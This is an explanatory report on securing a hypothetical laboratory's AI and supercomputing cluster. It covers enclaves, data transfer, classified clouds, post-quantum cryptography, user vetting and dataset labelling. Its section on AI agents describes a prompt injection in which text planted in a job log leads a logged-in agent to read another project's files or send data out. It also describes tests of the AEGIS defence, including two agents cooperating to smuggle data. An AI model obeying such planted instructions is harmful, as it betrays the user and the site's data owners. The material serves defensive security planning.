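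A restricted enclave is a part of the network with its own boundary, rules and list of admitted users. The boundary has to go around the enclave's nodes, their storage and their administrators together. Reserving some of the cluster's nodes is the cheap way to build an enclave, but the enclave is weak if it shares a file system with the open side. Guo and colleagues point out that administrators cannot effectively separate a storage system from the computers it serves, because whoever controls those computers controls the files. They add that a rogue machine attached to the storage could forge traffic on the fast network and perhaps gain privileges in other zones.

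The other cost is idle processors. Suppose the example site sets aside 20 of its 500 nodes, or 160 processors, and the enclave's users keep them busy half the time. Users on the open side cannot run jobs on them the other half. At $2 per processor-hour, the idle time costs $3,840 a day, or about $1.4 million a year. Large jobs also take longer in the enclave. A job that takes ten hours on all 4,000 processors would take more than ten days on 160, assuming it scales perfectly.

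A classified enclave has its own hardware in guarded rooms and admits only people with clearances. Unlike an air-gapped machine, it may connect to classified networks at other sites through encrypted links. The enclave excludes nearly all of the cluster's 1,000 outside users, and its users have to wait for staff to inspect and bring in any new open-source tool.

People tend to overrate air gaps. The IAEA notes that isolated zones always need occasional deliveries of information, such as updates on a USB drive or CD-ROM, and that each delivery gives an attacker an opportunity. Most investigators think Stuxnet reached the centrifuges at Natanz that way. Moving bulk data across an air gap is easier than one would expect. The example site's 500 terabytes would fit on 25 drives of 20 terabytes. At 250 megabytes per second, each drive takes 22 hours to fill and 22 to read, so staff who run the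 drives in parallel could move the whole collection in about two days. Small, frequent deliveries would be a far greater burden, because modern AI software changes every few weeks and staff would have to inspect each update and carry it across too.

The private data centre is the most separate of the six as long as it is only a neighbour. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* reports that NNSA invited bids for ten tracts totalling 3,103 acres, where developers would build, run and eventually dismantle the centres themselves. One of the two Oak Ridge parcels adjoined the national laboratory. DOE's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, described the Oak Ridge offer as more than a ground lease because it gave companies a chance to anchor a partnership with the laboratories. Such a partnership might be good for science, but every shared project weakens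 the separation. A laboratory that rents computing from the centre next door should therefore apply the same checks it would apply to an outside cloud provider.

The example site needs several of these arrangements at once. Most work can stay on the open cluster at level 5. Data that an owner may not share widely go to the 20-node enclave, and secret records go to a classified enclave or cloud. The material-protection systems stay in the materials building on their own network.

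### Moving data across a boundary

A separate cluster still has to receive the four institutions' data. Ordinary firewalls are bad at this. They examine every packet, and under a very large transfer they tend to drop a few. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. A standard approximation for one classic TCP connection is

speed ≈ packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate).

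With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 60 milliseconds (roughly coast to coast across the United States and back) and one packet lost in 10,000, the speed is about 2.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, 500 terabytes would take six and a half years. Actual transfers are faster because transfer programs open many connections at once and newer versions of TCP handle loss better, but the formula shows why a tiny loss rate matters so much.

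ESnet's engineers promoted a design called the Science DMZ to avoid the problem. It is a small stretch of network at the edge of the site, outside the main firewall, that contains little except data-transfer nodes, which are computers that run transfer software and almost nothing else. Routers check each connection against a short list of permitted partners, which they can do at full speed, and monitoring equipment inspects a copy of the traffic. The design gives up the firewall's detailed inspection and relies on the nodes being simple. The nodes are also attached to the cluster's storage, so an intruder who takes one over is already past the cluster's boundary. A Science DMZ is suitable for an open cluster but not for the materials building's network.

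The 500 terabytes take about 11 hours to transfer over a clean 100-gigabit-per-second link and 4.6 days at 10 gigabits per second. Most projects can wait five days for a dataset they will use for a year, so a laboratory should probably not weaken a boundary just to speed up the transfer.

The laboratory may, however, want outbound transfers to be slow. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, copying out a 1-terabyte model takes 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 116 days. Staff who review transfer records once a week could easily miss the faster theft, but they would have 16 chances to notice the slower one. A thief could need less time by settling for a compressed copy, and a file of passwords would still get out in seconds.

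The limit has to apply to total traffic across the boundary, because 100 stolen accounts each sending 100 kilobytes per second would together send 10 megabytes per second. A total of 100 kilobytes per second is 8.6 gigabytes a day. On the open cluster, that is less than 3 megabytes for each of 3,000 users, which is impractical because scientists there have good reasons to take large results home. In a restricted enclave with 30 users, it is 288 megabytes each, which is plenty for charts, tables and text.

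#### One-way gateways

Where data should travel in only one direction, the laboratory can install a one-way gateway. In a common design, an optical fibre joins a sender that has only a light source to a receiver that has only a light detector, so nothing can travel back. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* notes that, unlike a firewall, a gateway enforces the direction in hardware that nobody can reprogram. An intruder with an administrator's password can rewrite a firewall's rules.

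The receiver, however, cannot report missing data. The sending software therefore has to add redundancy or send everything twice, and the receiving software rebuilds each file and checks it against a digital fingerprint. Sending 500 terabytes twice over a 10-gigabit-per-second gateway would take more than nine days.

A one-way gateway protects against either leaks or harmful input, but not both, depending on its direction. A gateway into a classified enclave stops secrets from leaking back through it, but a malicious file can still enter. A gateway out of a building's ventilation controls lets safety engineers elsewhere see the temperatures and stops anyone outside from changing them, but it also releases whatever the readings reveal. The example site could use an inward gateway to supply its classified enclave with open datasets and published models.

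#### Reviewed transfer

Someone will eventually need to move a result out of the classified side. Staff first label the data, and a filter then accepts only simple formats, such as plain text or fixed tables, which have few places to hide anything. A trained reviewer reads the contents before releasing them.

Manual review works for a two-page summary, but a gigabyte of text is about 500,000 pages, which would take a reviewer five working years to read at 50 pages an hour. Reviewers cannot read model weights at all, so a model trained on secret records should stay on the secret side permanently, whatever its developers believe it has memorised.

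### NNSA's classified cloud and the argument about isolation

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Restricted Data classified at the Secret level, established with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The system is meant to connect the weapons laboratories, plants and other sites so that designers and manufacturers can use the same tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host NNSA's first Genesis Mission work. In January, NNSA had begun a $10 million pilot with AWS to test AI ideas in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

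NNSA calls this the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, but the agency already had classified clouds. MeriTalk reported in June 2025 that NNSA had just launched its fifth agency-wide cloud and that many of the five were classified. The same year, Sandia Lab News (2025) reported an award for a team that had put Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud and Office 365 on NNSA's national security network, partly to escape the limits of on-site equipment. The new step appears to be a single agency-wide approval specifically for secret weapons information.

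Other governments and agencies are also approving commercial cloud services for classified information. AWS's new service for cleared US defence contractors holds a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, the US military's standard for Secret data, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. NATO is being noticeably more cautious than NNSA. It has approved AWS for information marked NATO Restricted, its lowest classification, after Spanish authorities evaluated the service, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*.

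Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, defended the move at an AWS conference in Washington on the day of the announcement. He argued that NNSA had been the world's leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years because it needed them to model thermonuclear explosions. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him as saying that government "can no longer set the pace" in AI because industry spends so much more. He also said that a procurement cycle of five to seven years is too slow. He compared AI to a river that flows fastest in the middle, where industry is. In GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he said that agencies that build silos for security drift towards "the backwaters", while cloud customers keep up because their provider does.

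The arithmetic supports his argument, though he made it at a vendor's conference, where the audience was likely to be sympathetic. If the best processors double in speed every two and a half years, a machine that takes five years to buy runs at a quarter of the current best speed when it opens, and one that takes seven years runs at a seventh. Isolation can also weaken security directly, because isolated machines often run old software with known flaws.

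The case for isolation is that it limits what one breach exposes. Amazon's own chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said at the same event that stolen identities and insiders remain the main routes for states seeking defence data, and moving to a cloud does not remove either. Suppose each of NNSA's eight main sites has a 2 percent chance a year that someone steals or buys a cleared employee's access. With eight isolated systems, the expected loss is 0.16 of a site's secrets a year. With one shared system and no internal barriers, every such breach exposes all eight sites, so the expected loss is eight times as much, or 1.28. The shared system is safer only if it makes a breach more than eight times less likely, or if each login still opens only one site's data.

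The disagreement is about the cloud's internal boundaries. NNSA says the cloud maintains them, but it also promises to connect sites that now work separately. These aims are in tension, and outsiders cannot check how the agency has balanced them. A sensible test would be what someone with a single stolen login from one plant could read at a laboratory across the country. If they could read only that login's own projects, most of the objection would go away.

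The example site probably has a few dozen people working on secret data, too few to keep a modern classified cluster busy. It would likely do better in an accredited cloud than in its own enclave, if that question has a good answer. Its material-protection systems should stay out of any cloud. Williams was talking about design and simulation, where speed matters a lot, and alarm panels do not need the latest processors.

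### Encrypting the links

Every arrangement except the air gap sends data over lines that someone else could tap, so the laboratory encrypts the data. Usually, the two ends first agree on a secret key by a public-key method, which works over an open line even if they have never shared a secret before. They then encrypt the data with a symmetric method, in which both ends use that key.

The weak point is the first step, because the usual public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it later. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data are at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of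 years until an attacker can break the old encryption. For weapons information that must stay secret for 30 years on links that take four years to upgrade, the old methods would have to hold for 34 years. The risk is small for x-ray images that a group will publish next spring.

Agencies are replacing the old methods with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The two main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

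On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an internal Claude model. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is dramatically slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel also warned that improvements could change its view. Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

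Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for US classified systems, told the owners of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. A joint statement by NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, stresses that these unpublished findings are separate from the lattice papers, though many news reports confused the two. Officials have not named the affected methods. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. No official has confirmed this, but Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away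 from P-256, one of those curves.

NIST, which writes the civilian standards, responded on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with critical systems (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no dates. The two episodes favour moving quickly to ML-KEM, because the public attack on lattices is impractical and the secret problem seems to lie in the methods that ML-KEM replaces.

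The deadlines differ for the two halves of the example site. On the unclassified side, federal agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the White House budget office's memo on these dates does not apply to national security systems. Those systems follow CNSA 2.0, NSA's list of approved methods, which covers new purchases from January 1, 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency has kept its targets of 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for everything else, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

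The cryptographers' panel recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel also advised using the highest security level each application can support and systems whose methods staff can replace quickly. The cluster's links to the four institutions can follow this advice fairly easily because they run on ordinary computers and software.

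Classified links are harder to hedge because CNSA 2.0 allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, at their largest sizes, Valsorda explains, and both depend on lattices. For a few fixed links, such as the one between the example site and its headquarters, NSA could approve an older method alongside these algorithms, in which a courier carries symmetric keys to both ends. The link would then no longer depend on public-key mathematics alone. Couriers would be impractical for 3,000 users but are practical for two locked rooms. MeriTalk reports that NIST still considers its approved symmetric methods of at least 128 bits strong enough for the quantum era.

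Hardware is the most urgent part because the signatures a device uses to check its firmware, the built-in software that starts it, may be impossible to change after purchase, NSA warns, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An encryptor or one-way gateway ordered this month may stay in service for ten years or more, so the laboratory should write the post-quantum requirement into the contract now, even though the CNSA 2.0 rule for new purchases is four weeks away.

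## Admitting users, partner institutions and AI agents

The example laboratory has to admit 3,000 people to the open cluster, and 1,000 of them work for organisations it does not control. It has to verify who each person is and decide what they may use and when their access ends. It now has to do the same for software that acts in a user's name.

### From application to first job

If a chemist at a partner university wants to train a model on the cluster, the laboratory could admit her much as the University of Bristol admits users to Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs. Alam, Woods and colleagues, who built Isambard-AI, describe the process in detail in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024).

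On Isambard-AI, a staff member creates a project, gives it an end date and a share of the machine, and invites a principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for it. The investigator then invites the chemist and becomes her sponsor, vouching that she needs access. The investigator can remove her at any time, and she cannot invite anyone else. Registration requires both an invitation and proof of identity.

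The next step is identity proofing, which checks that the chemist is who she claims to be. She logs in through her university, which presumably looked at her documents when it hired her, and the laboratory relies on that check. Some users work for companies or government bodies outside the academic login network, so the Isambard team manages separate accounts for them. The chemist also needs a second login factor, such as a phone app that generates one-time codes, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

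A user's project might receive 20,000 processor-hours to use over six months. She chooses a username that works only for this project. A small program on her laptop then obtains a certificate, a signed file that lets her into the login computers for a short time. She submits her script and waits for the scheduler to run it. A job that uses 64 processors for ten hours takes 640 processor-hours from the allocation. The allocation also limits how much computing a thief could use through her account, to $40,000 worth at $2 per processor-hour.

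Isambard-AI removes members' permissions when the project ends. The chemist also loses access if she leaves her university, because she can no longer log in there. Automatic expiry matters because an intruder can use an abandoned account for a long time without anyone noticing.

### Vetting people

At a Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory, users who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, also go through a review. *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), a DOE order dated March 31, sets the rules. The laboratory submits a request explaining what the person will use, why, and for how long. Most foreign researchers must supply a CV that covers every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. Only a US citizen may approve the request. Approval lasts up to four years, or up to two years for people from countries on DOE's Sensitive Countries List and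 for anyone working on sensitive subjects.

Berkeley Lab asks hosts to allow 60 days for reviews of people from listed countries and has no way to speed them up. For other foreign visitors, it only needs to submit a request before they arrive, which takes about 21 days. An approval at Berkeley does not count at any other laboratory. The American Science Cloud can give a researcher one login for many laboratories, but she may still need separate permission from each.

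The weapons laboratories have stricter rules. Since April 15, 2025, the law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described the measure before the vote. According to PolicyRisk, the ban does not apply to permanent residents or IAEA inspectors, and the energy secretary can waive it after giving Congress 30 days' notice. In 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a bill to bar the same four nationalities from the national laboratories in general.

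Harrigan told the Washington Free Beacon that countries working to steal American technology should not have routine access to the places that develop it. Senator Joni Ernst has warned that China recruits scientists from the laboratories for its own military programmes. A visitor can also pick up know-how that never appears in a paper.

One argument for openness is that researchers publish most of what they do on an open cluster. DOE's order acknowledges that much of the department's unclassified work is international, and it exempts non-sensitive information that researchers will publish anyway. It also spares people from the countries of greatest concern one layer of review when they use facilities open to outside scientists, except at the weapons laboratories. Delay is another concern. If 100 of the example site's outside users each wait 60 days, together they lose up to 6,000 days of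 work on the cluster. Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, warned its users that longer vetting for seven countries could affect collaborations.

Nationality rules probably make most sense around the materials building, where a visitor could learn things that journals would not publish. They protect an open cluster much less, because the most common intruder there is someone using a properly admitted scientist's login. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory once divided its computing centre in a similar way, with one zone for all users, including foreign nationals from sensitive countries, and a smaller restricted zone with a different login method.

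A laboratory can also learn little from vetting about what a person will do three years later, so limits on what any one insider can reach matter as much as the background check. Isambard-AI has about 20 administrators, each with a separate administrator account and a hardware key, and none of those accounts controls every system. At the example site, managers should review the access of cluster administrators, and of staff who also work in the materials building, whenever any of them changes jobs. The security team also needs ways to detect misuse by people it has admitted.

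### Logging in through another institution

The chemist's university login is an example of federated identity, an arrangement in which one institution accepts logins that another has checked. On Isambard-AI it works like this:

1. She opens the supercomputer's login page and picks her university from a list.
2. The page sends her browser to the university's own login service, where she enters her password and any second factor the university requires. Bristol never sees the password.
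3. The university's service returns a signed statement of who she is. It travels through MyAccessID, a European hub that gives her one permanent identifier.
4. Bristol's identity broker, the program that handles these statements, accepts it and looks up which projects she belongs to.
5. The broker issues a token or certificate for those projects, which soon expires.

MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, a worldwide network of more than 80 academic federations, with over 8,000 services that either log users in or accept those logins. Alam and colleagues say one of eduGAIN's main problems is that a supercomputing centre has little control over how carefully each member checks identities.

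Attackers who take control of a partner's login service can sign statements in the name of anyone who works there, without needing a password, and the other institutions will accept them. A second factor that the partner checks does not help, because the attackers' statement can falsely claim that the check took place. If 250 of the example site's outside users came from one university, an attack on that university's login service would expose all 250 accounts at once, while the site planned for about two takeovers of outside accounts a year. Those users' accounts at every other centre would be exposed the same day.

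The laboratory can limit the damage by accepting a university's statements only about that university's own people, so that the attackers would get only the projects those people had joined. A second factor issued by the laboratory would block most of the false logins, provided that nobody can replace a lost token just by logging in through the university. Isambard-AI has "kill switches" that outside staff can use to cut off a user, or the whole login gateway, without waiting for the Isambard team. After blocking the partner, the laboratory would still have to end open sessions and search the 250 accounts for anything the intruders left behind. A breach of the hub would be worse, because it could affect everyone who logs in through it.

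### The 2020 break-ins

In May 2020, intruders moved between research supercomputers across Europe without breaking any login service. Most scientists connected by SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Each user created a matching pair of key files, kept the private one and copied the public one to every machine they wanted to reach. Anyone with the private key could log in to those machines. Users could protect it with a passphrase, but many didn't, to save typing, and a centre's administrators could not tell which keys had one.

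*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the attack from the University of Bath, one of the victims, where Davenport commanded the response. Scientists typically start on a small university machine and later get accounts on larger ones. SSH keeps files in each user's folder that list the other machines the user has visited and how to connect to them, so an intruder in one account often learned how to reach the next centre.

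According to the security company Duo, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich blamed the break-in on keys with blank passphrases on outside systems, combined with a software flaw that gave ordinary users administrator rights. Davenport says the unclassified community still does not know what the flaw was.

| System | Closed to users in 2020 | Conditions on return |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | May 11 to 21 | A key with a passphrase, plus a new password |
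| Balena, Bath | May 13 to 22 | New university passwords for recent users |
| LRZ machines, near Munich | Mid-May until after June 1 | New keys and passwords; planned access from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. only |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May to mid-June | No SSH keys until the centre added one-time codes |

LRZ's computers kept running jobs during the closure, but nobody could collect the results. The Flemish supercomputing centres saw nothing abnormal but still cancelled every key that users had uploaded before May 20, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

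The attackers' motive is still uncertain. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of research computing centres, found software mining the cryptocurrency Monero and victims in China, North America and Europe. Duo saw what looked like two separate groups of attacks, one that installed mining software and one that left only a backdoor. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said in the centre's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that nobody had confirmed any of the theories. A materials site should worry more about the backdoors, because an intruder who leaves one probably plans to return.

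Warnings reached sites more slowly than the attackers did. Edinburgh heard from the German centre at Jülich only through the British and German offices of the manufacturer Cray. At Bath, a mail filter marked the response team's messages as spam.

Several centres have since stopped relying on a key alone. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2020) required users to enter a one-time code, at most once an hour, for interactive work. Some scientific programs log in automatically at night, when nobody is there to type a code, so KIT also created "command keys". These need no code, but each can run only one command, which staff must approve in advance.

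Isambard-AI goes further by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. British staff were already discussing certificates two weeks after the break-ins, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). A stolen private key could work for years, but a certificate that lasts, say, 12 hours is useless by the next day. An intruder who controls the chemist's laptop can still act as her until the certificate expires.

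### Access rules for each zone

The intruders of 2020 did most of their damage after logging in, when they used ordinary accounts to gain administrator rights. The main US guidance on containing such intruders is SP 800-234, which NIST published in final form on May 4, 2026. This overlay adapts a general list of security controls to high-performance computing (HPC). The final version adapts 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), the same number as the public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). The rules below follow the draft's wording, so a site should check the final text before writing them into its own policy.

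| Zone | Ordinary users | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Log in here | Log in here too |
| Management | No access | Enter by an approved gateway, on a path that users do not share |
| Computing | Reach only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | May log in |
| Data storage | Use files through the file system but never log in to the servers | May log in |

Permission to enter one zone does not automatically carry over to another. Users need a second authentication factor to enter the system, and again to switch to a different identity inside it, such as an administrator's. Administrators should have separate ordinary accounts for their own research, so that they never run experiments with full control of the machine.

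LRZ's *Linux Cluster General Security Policies* already apply a similar rule to computing nodes, letting users reach a node only while their own job is running on it. This keeps an intruder with a stolen account from reaching the other 499 nodes of a cluster like the example site's. The separate path for administrators matters even more, because an intruder who takes over a login computer could otherwise wait there for an administrator to connect through it.

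Guo and colleagues note that operators often don't ask users to log in again during a session, because doing so could interrupt long jobs. An intruder who takes over an open session may therefore keep it for days. Guo and colleagues suggest locking the user's screen and using tools that keep a program running after its user disconnects, so that staff can close idle sessions without stopping the jobs.

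### Admitting an agent

The chemist may want an AI agent to read the logs of failed jobs, repair her scripts and resubmit them. Aalto University in Finland has already published advice for people who run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on its cluster. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a plan for a single hub at the Advanced Photon Source, an x-ray facility near Chicago, that would give agents access to instruments, analysis programs and supercomputers.

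Today an AI agent usually runs under its user's account and can do everything the user can. It would be safer to admit the agent separately, in steps that roughly match those for the user. The agent would get its own identity, with the user as its registered owner. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that name both the agent and the person or organisation behind it, so that investigators can trace any action back to a human. An agent has no personal history to vet, so staff would vet its software and model instead.

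The second authentication factor is harder for an agent, because it has no phone and can leak anything it can read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that never give the agent a reusable credential. Instead, an intermediary program holds the credential, checks each request against what the user has delegated and carries out permitted operations. The paper also covers ways to cancel a delegation. Cancelling must also cut off any other agents the first one has brought in, without disabling a shared agent that someone else still has the right to use.

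The agent's allocation should be based on its task rather than on the whole project. For a debugging job, the agent might get one folder, a short list of programs and 500 of the project's 20,000 processor-hours, with access expiring that evening. KIT's command keys are a primitive version of this.

### When a logged-in agent follows the wrong instructions

A zero-trust system checks every request, even one from a computer inside its own network. Isambard-AI's builders followed NIST's version, which grants users access one session at a time and can take the condition of their devices into account. These checks would have made the thefts of 2020 much less useful. They establish who is asking and what that account may do, but not why the request was made.

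That gap matters for agents because language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls an agent compromised this way a "hijacked authorized agent". Suppose the chemist belongs to projects A and B and asks her agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If someone has planted instructions in the job's log, the agent may read project B's files instead. Its login is valid, the file system permits the read, and the scheduler detects nothing unusual.

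The agent cannot ignore logs, because they contain the evidence it needs. Many agents send text to a commercial model over an encrypted connection that the site has approved, and secrets the agent finds can leave in the same messages. Li's paper describes the threat but reports no measurements.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, tested a defence called AEGIS, which applies attestation (producing signed evidence about a computer or program) to an AI agent's behaviour. Before the job starts, the user, a template or a language model supplies a profile of what the task requires, including folders, network addresses, programs and data limits, and AEGIS ties it to that one job. Software on each node records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes, and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. Depending on how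 serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend the job, or kill it and cancel its credentials.

The team tried four attacks on a single 256-core computer: planted text in shared files, planted text from another user's job on the same node, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second and before the agents had sent out more than about 520 bytes. In a separate simulation, three conventional defences each caught two of the four attacks, and software that checked each agent separately for unusual behaviour caught none. AEGIS caught all four with its list of known injection patterns switched on, but only three with the list off, which is the default setting.

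These results are promising but come from a small test that the designers wrote themselves. The leaks were small partly because the planted payloads were small. A 10-gigabit connection can send 625 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. At that rate, agents that took 1,000 actions a day would set off about 70 false alarms a day. The verifier used about 0.04 percent of processor time, but recording every file operation slowed a worst-case test by 24 to 28 percent.

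The profile is the weakest part. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot detect an action that the profile wrongly allows, and exploratory science is hard to describe in advance. A profile loose enough to let a chemist follow up a surprising result without interruption would also let a misled agent do the same things she can.

The example site can reduce the problem before buying anything like AEGIS. Isambard-AI already gives each person a different username for every project. If the chemist's agent runs under her project A username, the file system can prevent it from opening project B's files, whatever instructions the planted text contains. The laboratory could also run the agent's model on its own cluster and block the agent's other outside connections, which would remove the easiest route for sending out stolen data. The agent could still damage project A, so the chemist should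 keep a copy of her data where the agent cannot write.

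## Labelling, combining and checking datasets

The file system can keep the chemist's agent out of project B only after someone works out what project B's files contain and who may read them. At the example laboratory, this work starts with the four institutions that own the 500 terabytes. Suppose a university supplies x-ray images, a company supplies tests of its alloys, a public health institute supplies virus genomes, and an older government laboratory supplies 200,000 scanned reports, some from the 1950s.

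A data steward, the employee responsible for a collection, first finds out what each owner has and asks an authorized person to classify it. The steward then attaches a machine-readable label, records where the data came from, checks the files for errors and tampering, and admits them to whichever part of the cluster the label allows. While scientists use the data, the cluster logs which jobs read which files. When the agreement with the owner ends, staff delete the data and whatever else the agreement covers.

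The Department of Energy (DOE) is attempting something similar across its laboratories. The Genesis Mission executive order, printed in the Federal Register, gave DOE until March 24, 2026, to choose a first set of datasets and models, with provenance tracking, and to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies. DOE has since set up a team to connect its scientific data with NNSA's. It had already sought advice on a public-private consortium to curate the laboratories' data in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order left open who could use the platform. DOE also lacks a department-wide data strategy, so a steward probably has to reconcile several laboratories' labels by hand.

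### Who decides what a dataset is

The categories below are American, and they overlap. Much export-controlled information, for example, is also controlled unclassified information.

| Category | What it covers | Who decides | Place at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data the owner has published or is free to publish | The owner, after a DOE review if nuclear secrets might be present | Open cluster |
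| Proprietary | A company's trade secrets and unpublished results | The company, through its contract | Restricted enclave |
| Export-controlled | Technical information that the law keeps from certain countries and their citizens | The holder, under rules from the Commerce, State and Energy departments | Restricted enclave |
| Controlled unclassified | Unclassified information that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect | The agency, using categories in a national registry | Restricted enclave |
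| Secret national security information | Defence and foreign policy information whose release could seriously damage national security | Officials with authority that comes from the president | Classified enclave or cloud |
| Restricted Data | Information on nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material and on using it for energy | DOE's Director of Classification for new information; trained classifiers for documents | Classified enclave or cloud |

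"Secret" is strictly a level of damage, between Confidential and Top Secret, and Restricted Data can be at any of the three levels. The last two rows differ mainly in how information enters each category. An official has to decide that something is national security information. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a regulation in eCFR, the online code of US federal rules, DOE presumes that new information is Restricted Data as soon as it fits the legal definition, until the Director of Classification decides otherwise. The definition can also cover a private company's own research, but only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify that research, and only in writing.

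Most of the example site's data should raise no classification question. DOE presumes that basic physics, materials science, biology and medicine are unclassified, and the director is not allowed to classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need to. Occasionally a file might contain Restricted Data, and staff then have to protect it at the highest level it could turn out to have until someone reviews it. A trained classifier can decide only within their own subject and only from written guidance. If no guidance exists, the question goes to the director, who has up to 90 days to answer. The steward should therefore move a doubtful file to the classified side at once, so that the rest of the collection doesn't have to wait for a decision.

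The virus genomes fit this scheme badly, because no presumption like the one for nuclear information applies to them, even when the virus is dangerous. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that the White House had not finished revising its rules on screening orders for synthetic genes and on risky pathogen research. Until the rules are clearer, the health institute and the laboratory should agree on a label, and the restricted enclave is the sensible default for the riskiest sequences.

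The nuclear regulation could expire. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a direct final rule, *Zero-Based Regulating*, that sets expiry dates, which the department can extend, for a long list of regulations, including this one. The legal definition of Restricted Data would remain because it comes from the Atomic Energy Act, but the procedures for applying it might lapse.

### Why old records are hard

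Information is Restricted Data because of its content, so a 1955 report or a notebook can qualify even if it is unmarked. Much national security information is declassified automatically after a set time, but Restricted Data never is. Whether information is classified can also change in either direction, because DOE reviews its classification guides at least every five years and can classify new findings in a subject it had previously declassified.

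Journals, websites and leaked files may contain information that is still classified, because an unauthorised release does not declassify it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the US assessments of the war in Ukraine that circulated in Discord chat rooms in early 2023. A laboratory that trains a model on text from the web could easily pick up similar material. Staff with access to nuclear secrets must not confirm that a published item is classified or accurate, so even the steward's log needs careful wording. An entry on the open cluster that reads "removed, classified" would show every user which paper to look for.

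At ten minutes each, 200,000 reports would take about 33,000 hours to review, or three years for a team of six. Federal News Network reports that a Defense Department project at the University of Maryland has shown that machine learning can help manage and declassify records, though so far only as a proof of concept. If 2,000 of the reports were sensitive and a model caught 99 percent of them, 20 would still reach the open cluster. The laboratory could reasonably use such a model to choose which reports people read first, but it shouldn't let the model release any.

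### Recording where data came from

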